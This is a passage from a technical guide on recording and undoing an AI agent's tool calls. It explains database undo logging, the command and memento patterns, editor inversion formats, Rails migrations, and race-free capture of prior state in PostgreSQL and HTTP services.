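Restoring a before-image can also put data back in the wrong place. Databases keep indexes, which are sorted lists of keys that show where to find each record. A large index spreads over many pages. When a new key won't fit on a full page, the database splits the page and moves some of its keys to a new one.

Suppose an index page has room for four surnames. The agent adds a customer called Lim, and then another program adds one called Cole:

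| Step | Page 10 | Page 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Diaz, Khan, Moss | Not in use |
| The agent's call inserts Lim | Diaz, Khan, Lim, Moss | Not in use |
| Another program inserts Cole, and page 10 splits | Cole, Diaz, Khan | Lim, Moss |
| Undo by restoring the old page 10 | Diaz, Khan, Moss | Lim, Moss |
| Undo by finding Lim and deleting it | Cole, Diaz, Khan | Moss |

Restoring the old page damages the index. Cole disappears, Moss appears twice, and Lim, the only entry that should have been removed, is still there. Restoring only the bytes that held Lim would be no better, because those bytes may now belong to a different entry.

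The undo has to search for Lim again. Mohan and colleagues describe the same situation, with a key that has moved from page 10 to page 20 before the undo. ARIES searches the index from the top, finds the key on page 20 and deletes it there.

After this undo, the index takes up two pages instead of one, so the bytes on disk have changed. Graefe separates an index's contents from its physical layout. Two indexes with the same contents give the same search results, so the page split can stay. He describes such an undo as updating the database back to its original contents rather than reversing it bit by bit.

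Restoring old bytes can do damage even if no data moves. Wu's lecture slides, *Transaction Management Part II*, give an example in which two transactions insert records A and B into the same table. Both insertions change a header page that tracks the table's free space. If the database undoes the first insertion by restoring the old header, it can lose record B or corrupt the chain that links the free spaces. The database can avoid this by deleting record A in the normal way, which updates the header correctly.

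In Wu's slides, the database nevertheless logs the old value of each item it changes while an insertion is under way, and a lock prevents others from using the header. If the insertion fails before it finishes, the database writes those values back. Once the insertion is complete, the database logs the entry "delete A" and releases the header. From then on, undoing the insertion requires deleting the record.

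The arrangement suits tool calls with several steps. Suppose a tool creates a project, adds its members and sets its budget. If it fails after the second step and nobody else can have used the project yet, restoring the old values is simple and safe. Once the tool has finished and colleagues have started using the project, the undo should go through the service's normal operations.

### Why ARIES redoes by page and undoes by operation

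ARIES uses page-oriented redo, which repeats a change on the page named in the log entry without consulting any other page. Its undo can be logical, in which case it first finds the data again and may change a different page from the original.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified log of the surname index:

| Entry | Change | Page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert Lim | 10 |
| 2 | Split the page, moving Lim and Moss | 10 and 20 |
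| 3 | Insert Cole | 10 |
| 4 | Delete Lim, as the undo of entry 1 | 20 |

Suppose the computer then crashes before any of these changes has reached the disk. ARIES repeats all of them in the original order, including changes by unfinished transactions that it will undo afterwards. When it repeats entry 1, the split has not happened yet, so Lim belongs on page 10, as it did the first time. The page number in each entry is right because ARIES has already repeated every change before that entry.

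Undo doesn't have that advantage because it reverses only some operations, whereas redo repeats all of them in order (Balazinska 2007, *Lecture 11*). Undoing the insertion of Lim must leave the split and the insertion of Cole in place. The index's layout has changed since Lim was inserted, so the old page number may be wrong.

Entry 4 records page 20, where ARIES actually found the key. If ARIES has to repeat the undo after a crash, it can go straight to that page.

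Page-oriented redo is fast because it skips the search through the index. It also lets a database repair one damaged page from a backup and the log without reading the other pages. System R redid its index changes logically, so according to Mohan and colleagues it had to search the index again and sometimes changed a different page from the original.

Logical undo reduces waiting. If ARIES could undo an insert only on the page where it was made, other programs could not split that page and move Lim to page 20 until the transaction that inserted Lim had finished.

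After a crash, ARIES undoes a change without checking whether the page contains it, because the redo has just made sure that it does. Copying this would be dangerous in an agent's recorder, which has no equivalent redo. If a call to add 5 to a credit balance timed out without taking effect, subtracting 5 would remove credit that the agent never added.

### The same choice for agent tools

An agent usually works with customers, documents and calendar entries rather than database pages, and the service doesn't reveal where it stores them. The three forms still have rough counterparts. This is an analogy, with an object's ID in place of a page number:

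| Database form | Counterpart for an agent's tool call |
|---|---|
| Physical | Write back the whole object as it was |
| Logical | Call an inverse operation |
| Physiological | Find the object by its ID and restore only certain fields |

The last row is the loosest match. A physiological entry can contain an operation such as "subtract 5", whereas restoring a field writes back its old value. Doing so preserves later changes to the object's other fields but overwrites any later change to the same field.

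Suppose the tool call close_customer(7) closes record 7 and lowers the count of open customers on the company's dashboard. Another program then adds 3 to the credit, and a supervisor wants to undo the closure. Assume only closing or reopening a customer through the service changes the count.

| Step | Status | Credit | Open customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | open | 100 | 50 |
| After the closure and the added credit | closed | 103 | 49 |
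| Undo by writing back the whole record | open | 100 | 49 |
| Undo by restoring the status field | open | 103 | 49 |
| Undo by calling reopen_customer(7) | open | 103 | 50 |

Writing back the whole record repeats the mistake made with the before-image of 100. The teaching notes *Operation Logging* describe the same problem in a database, where two transactions change different records on one page. Restoring the page to undo the first transaction would destroy the second's work, so the log has to track changes to individual records, if not smaller units. The notes also suggest logging only the updated fields, to save space.

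Copying the whole object still has advantages. The recorder only needs to be able to read and write the object, and the copy includes fields that the developer didn't know the tool would change. Running the undo twice normally does no harm. A whole copy is probably the best choice for a configuration file that only the agent edits, and it is the natural choice for undoing a deletion, which removes every field.

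Restoring only the fields that a call changed preserves other people's work in the rest of the object, but it requires a complete list of those fields, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if closing a customer also cancels a reminder, an undo that restores only the status leaves the reminder cancelled.

An inverse operation lets the service update its own details, such as the dashboard count. If a field holds a number, an inverse operation can also preserve later additions to it. But an operation may not be an exact inverse even if its name suggests it is. For example, reopen_customer(7) might also send the customer a welcome message.

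Some inverse operations are hard to construct. Haerder and Reuter warn that in databases where the links between records carry information, working out the inverse of a deletion can take a great deal of work. A tool that deletes a customer and years of linked orders presents the same problem.

A tool's designer can sometimes avoid logging a copy of a deleted record by changing how the delete operation works. Graefe describes databases that delete a record by marking it invalid and reclaim its space later. The log then needs to record only the change to the mark, and the undo removes the mark. Similarly, a service's delete tool could archive customers instead of erasing them. Calling restore_customer(7) would then reverse the deletion of customer 7 for as long as the service keeps the archive.

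When an agent adds an item to a list, the undo record should identify the item by its ID rather than its position. If the record is "delete item 4" and a colleague then adds an item at the top, the undo deletes the wrong one. Lines in a text file usually have no IDs, so undoing an edit there may require a merge with the later edits.

### A rule for choosing

The condition for subtraction applies to all of these undos. Restoring the status commutes with adding credit, because they affect different fields. Writing back the whole record doesn't commute with either kind of change. A developer can therefore choose an undo that commutes with whatever other people and programs are likely to do to the object before the undo runs.

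In practice, this comes down to a few checks for each kind of call:

1. If nobody else can change the object before the undo, write back the whole object. The same applies if the call deleted it, provided that the service lets the recorder re-create it fully.
2. If the call adds to or subtracts from a number that everyone else also changes only by adding and subtracting, use the opposite amount. Check for caps and rounding, and make sure that the undo runs once.
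3. If the call overwrites certain fields of a shared object, find the object by its ID and restore those fields.
4. If the call also changes other data, such as counts or linked records, use the service's own inverse operation where a test shows that it restores everything. Otherwise, record the other data too.

Suppose the agent adds 5 to the credit in a shared customer record, sets the status to "closed" and replaces the phone number. A sensible undo record would hold the operation "subtract 5" for the credit and the old values of the other two fields. ARIES allows the same mixture in its log.

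If the developer can't predict how others will use the object, the recorder should store the whole before-image together with the operation and its arguments. Whoever runs the undo can then restore a single field from the image or subtract the amount in the command. If the recorder stored only "subtract 5" and the service had capped the credit, the undo would subtract too much, and there would be no earlier value to restore.

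## Building undo into tool code: the command and memento patterns

Once a developer has decided that undoing set_status requires the old value and undoing add_credit doesn't, somebody has to build that decision into the code that makes the calls. Two standard designs for this come from editing software. *Design Patterns* (1994), a catalogue of program designs by Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides, calls them "command" and "memento". Both use objects, which bundle data with the functions that work on it.

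A command object represents one action. It holds the action's arguments, a function that performs the action and, in programs with undo, a function that reverses it. A memento holds the saved state of another object, in a form that the rest of the program can keep but not read.

### A command object is more than a logged command

The command pattern is the textbook way to add undo to a program, but a log of past commands is not enough to undo them if it omits the state they replaced. Game Programming Patterns' *Command* illustrates this with a game in which the player moves units around a map. The first version of its command object holds only the unit and its destination, so a log of these commands would not show where the unit came from.

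The version with undo has two more fields, xBefore and yBefore. When the command runs, it saves the unit's current position in these fields as a before-image and then moves the unit. The undo function moves the unit back to the saved position.

The command reads the position when it runs, not when the program creates it. For an agent, these moments can be far apart. If the agent proposes set_status(7, "closed") while record 7 is "open", and a supervisor approves the call an hour later, the record may be "pending" by then, and "pending" is the value to save. (Another program could still change the status between the read and the write, which is a matter for the next section.)

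Many games also record every command so that they can replay a match. A replay doesn't need xBefore and yBefore, because the game starts from the same position and repeats the same moves. A program can therefore keep old positions in its command objects in memory but leave them out of the command file on disk. Anyone evaluating an agent's recorder should check whether the old values survive a restart. If the recorder saves only each command's name and arguments, undo will work in a demonstration but fail after a restart.

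*Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects* (Myers and Kosbie, 1996) describes Amulet, a toolkit for graphical programs. Each command object in Amulet has a place for the current value and another for the previous one, and the default undo function swaps them. Cutting a shape out of a drawing doesn't fit this scheme, so the Cut command keeps the removed shape.

A command doesn't need to record the old value if its arguments are enough to undo it. The notes titled *Command Pattern* give the example of adding one to a number.

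### What a memento keeps private

Undo code often can't access everything it would have to restore. The University of Maryland's *Memento Pattern* points out that objects frequently make only some of their internal state public. For example, a shape in a drawing program might expose its position but not its shading settings.

With a memento, the object saves and restores its own state. UAH's *Memento* calls this object the originator, and the code that may need to undo the change the caretaker. The caretaker gets a memento from the originator, then calls the originator to make the change. To undo the change, the caretaker passes the memento back, and the originator restores its state from it.

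The caretaker never reads the memento's contents. *Memento, Command, Command Processor* (Whitney, 2001) describes a memento with two interfaces. The "wide" interface lets the originator read and write all the saved values, while the "narrow" one lets other code only hold the memento or destroy it. If a programmer later adds a field to the shape, only the shape's own save and restore functions have to change.

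A memento doesn't have to contain the object's whole state. In Whitney's sample code, changing an object's name returns a memento that contains only the old name. But the sample's restore function is written for full mementos. Given this partial one, it would restore the name, replace the object's list of items with nothing, and then crash when it tried to read a number that the memento lacks. A restore function for partial mementos has to distinguish fields that were empty from fields that weren't saved.

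### One tool wrapper built three ways

A tool wrapper is code that sits between the agent and a service, so it can record information about each call. The sketches below leave out failed calls and keep the history in memory. They assume the service can save and later restore all or part of a record.

The simplest wrapper stores only inverse calls:

```
inverse of add_credit(id, amount) is add_credit(id, -amount)

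call(name, id, value):
    service.run(name, id, value)
    if name has an inverse:
        history.add(inverse of this call)
    else:
        history.add("no undo")

undo(entry):
    if entry is "no undo": report an error
    else: service.run(entry)
```

A wrapper that uses only mementos treats all calls alike:

```
call(name, id, value):
    saved = service.save(id)
    service.run(name, id, value)
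    history.add(id, saved)

undo(id, saved):
    service.restore(id, saved)
```

The last wrapper has a command object for each tool, which stores a memento only if the arguments are not enough:

```
command AddCredit(id, amount):
    run():   service.run("add_credit", id, amount)
    undo():  service.run("add_credit", id, -amount)

command SetStatus(id, new):
    run():   saved = service.save(id, only "status")
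             service.run("set_status", id, new)
    undo():  service.restore(id, saved)

call(command):
    command.run()
    history.add(command)
```

Suppose record 7 is "open" with a credit of 100. The agent calls set_status(7, "closed") and then add_credit(7, 20), which leaves the record "closed" with a credit of 120.

| | Inverse calls only | Mementos only | Commands with mementos |
|---|---|---|---|
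| Stored for set_status | "no undo" | open, 100 | open |
| Stored for add_credit | add_credit(7, −20) | closed, 100 | 20, the amount to subtract |
| After undoing both calls, newest first | closed, 100 | open, 100 | open, 100 |
| After undoing only set_status | closed, 120 (error) | open, 100 | open, 120 |

The wrapper with inverse calls can't reopen the record. The memento wrapper restores everything if you undo the changes in reverse order, but undoing set_status alone also removes the 20 that the agent added afterwards. Only the wrapper with command objects gives the right result in both cases.

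AddCredit is correct only if the service has no cap on credit. If there is a cap, the developer can make AddCredit save the old credit too, without changing SetStatus or the rest of the wrapper.

### How editors obtain the old value

ProseMirror, a toolkit for building text editors, breaks every edit into small steps. Its source code defines a function that inverts a step, given the document as it was before that step.

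Suppose a document has one paragraph, "status: open". ProseMirror numbers the positions in a document, and the word "open" lies between positions 9 and 13. The step that closes the record contains two positions and the new text:

```
replace 9 to 13 with "closed"
```

Its inverse is:

```
replace 9 to 15 with "open"
```

The 15 can be calculated from the step because "closed" has six letters, but the step doesn't contain the word "open", so ProseMirror has to copy it from the earlier document. According to the ProseMirror guide, the undo history stores the inverse of each change as it happens. It already has the old text when the user asks for an undo.

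The editor Quill represents edits in a format called Delta, whose function for inverting an edit also takes the document as it was before the edit. *invert method*, from a version of Delta for the programming language Dart, shows which edits need that earlier document. The code inverts an insertion by deleting the same number of characters, so it needs only the length of the inserted text. To invert a deletion, it copies the deleted text from the earlier document, and to invert a formatting change, it looks up the old formatting there.

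ShareDB, which lets several people edit the same data at once, takes a different approach. According to ShareDB's *OT Types*, it comes with one format for operations, json0. Every json0 operation has an inverse, and for that reason, as Socket's *ot-json0* explains, an operation that deletes content has to include the content. The two example calls would look like this in json0, where "p" is the path to the field, "od" the old value, "oi" the new one and "na" a number to add:

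```
{p: ["status"], od: "open", oi: "closed"}
{p: ["credit"], na: 20}
```

A program inverts the first operation by swapping "open" and "closed", and the second by changing 20 to −20. It doesn't need the earlier document for either. The first operation already contains the old status, which whoever created it had to look up.

A log of json0 operations is therefore enough for undo, even though it looks like a command log. Plate, another toolkit for text editors, also inverts operations without consulting the document. Each operation that creates, replaces or deletes a separate section of the document records whether that section existed beforehand.

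The advantage of the json0 approach for an agent's recorder is that each entry is complete by itself. But the wrapper should fill in the old value from a fresh read instead of asking the model for it. A model that read record 7 twenty calls ago might supply "pending" when the status is now "open". An undo would then restore a status the record didn't have just before the call.

### What Rails can and can't reverse

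Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, has to reverse changes to the structure of a database. Developers write these changes as migrations, short programs that Rails can run forwards and, in many cases, backwards. The guide to Ruby on Rails describes two ways to change the default value of a column called "approved" from true to false:

```
change_column_default :products, :approved, false
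change_column_default :products, :approved, from: true, to: false
```

Both lines make the same change. Rails can reverse only the second, because it contains the old default. Rails doesn't check the "from" value when it makes the change, so a developer who writes the wrong one will get the wrong default back.

Removing a column works similarly. According to reinteractive, a software company, Rails can reverse the removal if the developer includes the column's type and options in the command, because it can then recreate the column. The new column has the right type but none of the old values. "Reversible" here refers to the structure of the database, so an agent that assumed it also covered the data could lose a column of customer phone numbers.

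If Rails can't work out the inverse, the developer can write the backward step by hand, and Rails runs whatever it contains. One example in the guide sets the price of every product to "free". Its backward step finds the products whose price is "free" and sets the price to "original_price". Taken literally, this writes the text "original_price" into every product. The migration doesn't save the original prices before overwriting them, so the backward step can't restore them.

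For changes that destroy data, the Rails guide recommends that the backward step raise an error called IrreversibleMigration. Rails shows this error only when someone tries to reverse the migration, after the data is gone. An agent's wrapper should warn that a call can't be undone before making it, while a person can still stop it or copy the data.

### Memory, programming work and hidden state

Game Programming Patterns advises against saving a full memento for every command, because most commands change only a small part of an object. If a customer record takes up 4 KB, full mementos for a thousand calls to set_status take up about 4 MB, while the old statuses alone would need only a few kilobytes.

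Programs that never overwrite their data need less memory to keep old versions. When someone edits one paragraph of a 200-paragraph document in ProseMirror, the program creates a new document that shares the other 199 paragraphs with the old one. A wrapper around an online service usually can't do this, because the service overwrites its records.

Mementos need the least programming. According to San José State University teaching material, writing an undo function for every command can be a lot of work. Suppose a service has twelve tools that change customer records. The memento wrapper needs one pair of save and restore functions for all twelve, and a thirteenth tool would need no new undo code if it changes nothing outside those records.

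yWorks' *IMementoSupport* documents a commercial example, the undo feature of the diagram software yFiles. A developer only has to define how to get and apply an item's state. The software reads the state at the beginning and end of an edit and, if the two differ, creates an undo entry from them. This also keeps edits that changed nothing out of the undo history.

Command objects need more code, but tools of the same kind can share it. If eight of the twelve tools overwrite a single field, one command such as SetField(id, field, new) can handle all eight, much as Amulet's default undo swaps any pair of values. The developer then writes five commands instead of twelve. For unusual tools, a command can fall back on a full memento. Mitsch, in *Software Design Patterns*, gives the example of a "Replace All" command in a text editor. As with the bulk update of open customers, the arguments alone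 can't reverse the change if the file already contained the new word, so the command should save the old text.

Both patterns have trouble with objects that belong to an outside service, because the service may not expose all of their state. A developer can add a save function to any object inside their own program, but a wrapper around an outside service can read only what the service returns. Suppose closing a customer record starts a hidden 30-day countdown to deletion. The memento wrapper would save and restore every visible field, but the service might still delete the record a month later.

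A true memento would have to come from the service. The service could save the full record, including the countdown, and return a token that the wrapper can hand back but not read. This would keep private customer data out of the agent's history. But a supervisor couldn't inspect the token to see what the undo would change, so the wrapper should also save the visible fields. Without a token, the service's own inverse operation may be the only way to stop the countdown, and a developer would have to test whether it does.

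### Undoing one action out of order

Most editors undo actions strictly from newest to oldest. To reverse the first of ten agent calls this way, the wrapper would have to undo all ten and then repeat the nine good ones. If one of those nine sent an email, the recipient would get it twice.

*A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (Berlage, 1994) proposed a way to undo a single command and leave the later ones in place. The mechanism uses only that command and the current state, and undoes the command "if that is meaningful". For example, undoing a colour change makes no sense if the user has since deleted the shape. Berlage argued that ignoring the history in between is also more natural for users.

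Ignoring the history causes trouble when two commands overwrite the same field. Suppose the agent makes two calls on record 7, which starts as "open":

| Call | Status afterwards | Saved old status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. set_status(7, "pending") | pending | open |
| 2. set_status(7, "closed") | closed | pending |

A supervisor now wants to undo only call 1. The SetStatus command above would write "open", which would also cancel call 2. If call 1 had never happened, the record would still be "closed", so the wrapper should leave the status alone. But it should change the old status saved for call 2 from "pending" to "open". Otherwise, undoing call 2 later would bring back the status the supervisor had rejected. To make this correction, the wrapper has to search the history for later calls that changed the same field.

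A person who sees "open" appear on screen can decide whether that was intended. An agent's undo may run with nobody watching, so the wrapper should at least check for later calls to the same field and report them.

Selective undo also takes more code. In Amulet, a command needs two functions for ordinary undo and redo but six for selective undo. In return, Myers and Kosbie's design lets the user undo a command for only some of the objects it affected. If a user deletes several shapes with one command, Amulet can bring back one and leave the others deleted. The same feature would help if close_inactive(90) closed 400 customers and only a few of them needed to be reopened. The command object would need to store each customer's old status separately.

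In a text document, an unrelated edit can shift the text that an undo has to change. If a colleague types "VIP " at the start of the paragraph "status: closed", the word "closed" moves from positions 9–15 to positions 13–19. The ProseMirror guide explains how a program can adjust a step's positions to allow for such edits, so the undo still replaces the right word. If the colleague has deleted the whole paragraph, the adjustment fails because the step has nothing left to change.

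An adjusted step can also be invalid in the current document, and the guide's usual advice is to drop it. That is reasonable in an editor, where the user can see the text. An agent's wrapper should report any undo step it drops, because a supervisor would otherwise assume the undo had worked.

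## Capturing the prior state completely and at the right moment

The simplest way to capture a before-image is to read the record and then change it. The SetStatus command in the previous section does this by saving the old status and then calling the service. If someone else changes the record between these two steps, the saved status is out of date when the agent's change takes effect.

Suppose record 7 is "open", and a colleague marks it "disputed" because the customer has contested an invoice:

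| Time | Event | Status | Saved before-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00.0 | The recorder reads the record | open | open |
| 14:02:00.1 | A colleague sets the status to "disputed" | disputed | open |
| 14:02:00.2 | The agent's call sets it to "closed" | closed | open |
| 14:30 | A supervisor undoes the agent's call | open | open |

Without the agent, the record would now be "disputed". The undo has destroyed the colleague's change, and if the company sends payment reminders to customers marked "open", this one will get a reminder for the contested invoice. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because the undo wrote back the before-image recorded there.

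Checking for changes made after the agent's call (covered in a later section) doesn't catch the error, because the status stayed "closed" from the call until the undo. If the before-image covers the whole record, the undo erases every change made between the capture of the before-image and the agent's call.

A short gap makes the error rare but doesn't prevent it. If other people change a record every ten minutes on average, one of them will change it during a 0.2-second gap about once in 3,000 calls. If the recorder reads the record when the agent proposes the call, and a supervisor takes an hour to approve it, other people will change the record six times on average during the gap.

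To close the gap completely, the recorder needs help from the service:

| Remedy | What the service must offer |
|---|---|
| Read and write in one transaction | Transactions, and a way to lock the data read |
| Have the write return the old values | A command that does this |
| Have the database save the old values itself | Permission to install a trigger |
| Write only if the record hasn't changed | Version tags that the service checks |
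| Lock the record from the read to the write | Locks that apply to every other writer |

### Capturing and changing in one transaction

If the recorder stores the before-image in the same transaction as the change, the database keeps both or neither, but the before-image can still be out of date. PostgreSQL runs transactions at the Read Committed level by default. According to its documentation, each query then sees the data that other transactions had committed before the query began, so two reads in one transaction can return different data. In the timeline above, putting the read and the write in one transaction would still save "open" as the before-image and overwrite "disputed".

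The read also has to lock the row:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT status FROM customers WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE;
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = 7;
COMMIT;
```

FOR UPDATE prevents other transactions from changing the row until this one ends, so the before-image is correct whichever change comes first. If the colleague's change is already under way, the SELECT waits for it to finish and returns "disputed". If the agent locks the row first, the colleague's change waits until the agent's transaction ends.

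Row locks are not enough for a bulk update. Suppose the agent changes every customer with status "open" to "closed", and the recorder first reads and locks the open rows, customers 7 and 9. Before the UPDATE runs, another program adds customer 10, also with status "open". The UPDATE closes customer 10 too, but the before-image doesn't include that row, so an undo leaves customer 10 closed.

A developer can avoid this by limiting the UPDATE to the IDs the recorder captured. PostgreSQL's stricter Repeatable Read level also works, because every query in the transaction then reads the same version of the data. If someone has changed one of the rows in the meantime, the UPDATE fails and the recorder has to start again.

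### Commands and triggers that provide the old values

Since version 18, PostgreSQL has been able to return the old values from the command that overwrites them:

```
UPDATE customers SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'
RETURNING id, old.status, new.status;
```

This leaves no gap between a read and a write. For the bulk update above, which closed customers 7, 9 and 10, the command returns all three rows with the old status "open" and the new status "closed", including customer 10, whom the separate read missed. This list is what's needed to undo the update, and the recorder doesn't have to work out separately which rows the condition matched.

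According to PostgreSQL, an UPDATE in version 16 could return only a row's new content, whereas a DELETE already returned the deleted row. A recorder on that version can therefore capture deleted rows from the statement's output, but not overwritten values.

The feature also helps with commands that insert a row or, if its ID already exists, update it. PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains that the old values are normally empty when the command inserts a row but not when it updates an existing one. The recorder can use this difference to determine whether an undo should delete the row or restore its old values. It should check the old ID rather than the old status, because an existing row might have had an empty status.

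The old values were not always correct in the first releases of version 18. Boberg (2026), in *BUG #19536*, reported an error in a table with a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically when a certain kind of change occurs. Two sessions changed the same number:

| Step | Number in the table | Returned to session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | |
| Session 1 adds 10 but does not commit yet | 7 | |
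| Session 2 asks to add 1 and has to wait | 7 | |
| Session 1 commits | 17 | |
| Session 2 continues and adds 1 | 18 | Old value 7, new value 18 |

The old value should have been 17. If session 2 had been an agent, an undo that restored 7 would also have removed the 10 that session 1 added.

The error occurred only if the table had a trigger that ran before each update, even one that did nothing. Developers often use such triggers to fill in "last modified" columns. *Fix RETURNING OLD with BEFORE UPDATE trigger and concurrent update* (Rasheed, 2026) explains that the trigger code waited for session 1 and fetched the new version of the row, but the update code still took the old values from the outdated version.

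PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026) contains the fix and corrects a second error, in which PostgreSQL read "(old).status" as the new status. A recorder that used the parentheses would have stored "closed" as the before-image of a change to "closed". Anyone who relies on this feature should therefore use version 18.6 or later.

A recorder can check an addition by confirming that the old value plus the amount added equals the new value. If the old value is 7, the amount is 1 and the new value is 18, the record is inconsistent. The recorder can't use this check when a change overwrites a status.

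A database trigger can also capture the prior state by copying each row's old values into a history table in the same transaction as the change. This works with databases that can't return old values from an UPDATE, and it captures changes that a tool's developer didn't anticipate. But somebody needs permission to install the trigger on every table the agent can change. The trigger also runs for everyone's changes, so the recorder has to give the database an identifier for the agent's call, which the trigger stores with each row so that each entry can be matched to a call.

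### Writing only if the record hasn't changed

A recorder usually reaches an online service through HTTP, the protocol of the web, and can't open a database transaction there. It may still be able to make its write conditional. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, describes how to do this with entity tags, or ETags. An ETag is a short string that the service sends with a record to identify its version. The recorder includes this tag in the If-Match header of its write. If the record now has a different tag, the service must not make the change.

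| Step | Status | Current tag |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder reads the record and saves "open" and the tag "a1" | open | a1 |
| A colleague sets the status to "disputed" | disputed | b2 |
| The recorder sends the agent's change, on condition that the tag is "a1" | disputed | b2 |
| The service refuses with error 412, "Precondition Failed" | disputed | b2 |

The recorder can then discard its before-image and read the record again. It shouldn't repeat the call without checking with the agent, because the agent decided to close an open record and might not decide to close a disputed one.

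Many services ignore If-Match. Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that support is optional and that most resources don't look for the header, although the standard's wording makes the check sound compulsory. A service that ignores the header makes the change even when the tag doesn't match and reports success, so the recorder seems protected when it isn't. A developer can test for this by sending a write with an invented tag to a test record. If the write succeeds, the service is ignoring the header.

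Even a service that checks the tag may report success when the tag doesn't match. The standard allows this if the requested change appears to have taken effect already, for example because the first response got lost and the client sent the request again. This is convenient for most programs, but it can cause a recorder to log a change the agent didn't make. Suppose the recorder reads "open", a colleague closes the record, and the agent then tries to close it too. The service may report success. The recorder then saves "open" as the before-image, and an undo reopens a record that the colleague closed on purpose. Where clients make similar changes without coordinating, Fielding recommends that services always return error 412 when the tag doesn't match.

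Some services provide only "weak" tags, which can stay the same after minor changes. If-Match requires a strong comparison, and Cox noted on the same mailing list that a weak tag can never pass one. A service that follows the standard would therefore refuse every write conditional on a weak tag.

If a service has no tags, the recorder can try the If-Unmodified-Since header, which compares modification dates. These dates are only precise to the second, so two changes within the same second can look like one. In the timeline at the start of this section, the recorder's read, the colleague's change and the agent's call all fell within one second.

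Another header, If-None-Match with the value "*", makes the service write only if nothing exists at that address yet. The undo then needs no before-image, as with the earlier create_file tool that fails when the path is taken.

The tag also covers only the record at the address the recorder writes to. If the recorder reads /customers/7 but the agent's tool closes the customer through /customers/7/close, the service may not apply the first address's tag to the second. An unchanged tag on the customer doesn't show that the customer's orders are unchanged either.

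Some services let a client lock a record before reading it and release the lock after the write. The lock must apply to everyone, including people who use the service's website. A lock inside the agent's own wrapper only stops that wrapper's calls from interfering with one another. Locks on online services usually expire, so that a crashed program can't block a record forever. If the lock expires before the agent's write arrives, someone else can again change the record between the agent's read and its write.

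### Planarian's database proxy step by step

Planarian, an agent runtime described by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, captures before-images for databases that agents reach through MCP. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program that stands between it and the database's MCP server. For each SQL statement, the proxy works as follows:

1. It checks whether it can make the statement reversible. If not, it rejects the statement before the database runs it.
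2. It adds a query before the statement to copy the table data that an undo will need.
3. It adds a query after the statement to record the keys (the identifiers) of the rows that the statement affected.
4. It sends all three to the database as one transaction, so a failure in any of them cancels the others.
5. When the transaction has succeeded, it adds the steps for reversing the statement to an undo log.

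The undo restores changed and deleted rows from the copies. Added rows have no earlier version to copy, so the undo uses their keys to delete them. For example, suppose the agent makes three changes:

| Agent's statement | What the undo uses | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| Add a customer, who gets the ID 13 | The key 13, recorded afterwards | Delete row 13 |
| Change customer 13 from "open" to "closed" | Row 13, copied beforehand | Set the status back to "open" |
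| Delete customer 8 | Row 8, copied beforehand | Insert row 8 again |

Planarian undoes the changes from last to first. It inserts customer 8, reopens customer 13 and then deletes customer 13. In the opposite order, it would delete customer 13 first and then have no row to reopen. The proxy holds a lock while it handles each request, so requests run one at a time and the log lists them in the order they ran.

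The mechanism depends on the strong assumption that no other tenant (another user or program sharing the service) affects the data the agent can read or change. The proxy's lock applies only to requests that pass through the proxy. The transaction alone doesn't keep out a colleague who works in the same database through another program. Unless the first query also locks the rows, the colleague can mark record 7 "disputed" after the proxy has copied it and before the agent's statement closes the record.

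An undo could do more harm to new rows. In the earlier example, another program added customer 10 just before the agent's bulk update closed all open customers. If this happened after the proxy made its copies, customer 10 would be among the affected keys but not among the copied rows. The same would be true of a row the agent had added, so an undo that relied only on these two lists would delete customer 10 instead of reopening that customer.

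Planarian's method therefore suits a database that only the agent uses, such as a private test copy. For a shared customer database, a developer would have to add row locks or take the old values from the UPDATE itself. Guo and colleagues tested the proxy on 50 database tasks and found that it added 3% to the time, but they didn't measure whether captures stay correct while someone else is writing.

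The proxy rejects statements it can't reverse, which makes it predictable but limits what the agent can do. The prototype handles only SQL, because the rules for rewriting a request depend on the service behind it. To protect a calendar or a ticket system the same way, a team would have to write new rules for each. If a service already keeps versions of its data, the proxy can use those instead.

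### What a capture can leave out

A capture can happen at exactly the right moment and still lack some of what the undo needs. The gap often stays hidden until someone uses the restored data:

| What the undo can't restore | Example | What people notice after the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Fields the service never returns | A deleted customer's password | The customer can't log in |
| Fields the service partly hides | A bank account number shown as "****4242" | The asterisks have replaced the real number |
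| Later pages of a long list | The service returned 100 of 340 orders | 240 orders are missing |
| Records deleted along with the main one | A deleted customer's orders | The customer has no orders |
| Attachments | A signed contract, for which the record holds only a link | The link leads nowhere |
| Permissions | The list of people who could open a deleted folder | Colleagues can't open it, or too many people can |
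| IDs set by the server | Customer 7 comes back as customer 44 | Old invoices refer to a customer who doesn't exist |
| Timestamps set by the server | "Last activity" is now today | close_inactive(90) skips a customer who has been inactive for years |
| Effects of automation | Closing a record cancelled a subscription in another system | The record is "open" but the subscription is still cancelled |

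When a service returns a list in pages, the first page can be mistaken for the whole list. The recorder has to request pages until none are left and, if the service reports a total, compare it with the number of items received. Items can also move while the recorder reads. Suppose it has read orders 1 to 100, and another program then deletes one of them. The order in position 101 moves up to position 100, so the recorder misses it when it continues from position 101. If the service allows it, the recorder can avoid this problem by requesting the orders that come after the ID of the last one it read.

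The before-image usually contains a record's old ID and timestamps, but the service may not accept them when the recorder re-creates the record. If customer 7 is re-created as customer 44, the recorder has to attach the restored orders to 44. It also has to save the mapping from 7 to 44, because older undo records still refer to customer 7.

Waghmare and Sufi found a less visible gap in Git. Git's staging area holds the version of each file that will go into the next commit, which can differ from the version on disk. Suppose someone stages a settings file with a timeout of 30 seconds, then changes the timeout on disk to 60. The agent then calls a tool that clears the staging area. Staging the file again, the obvious way to undo this, would stage the version with 60 instead of the one with 30.

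In their tests, this undo worked when the two versions were the same and failed when they differed. The file on disk never changed, so in the settings example nobody would notice the failure before the next commit recorded the wrong timeout. A complete capture would need a separate copy of the staged version.

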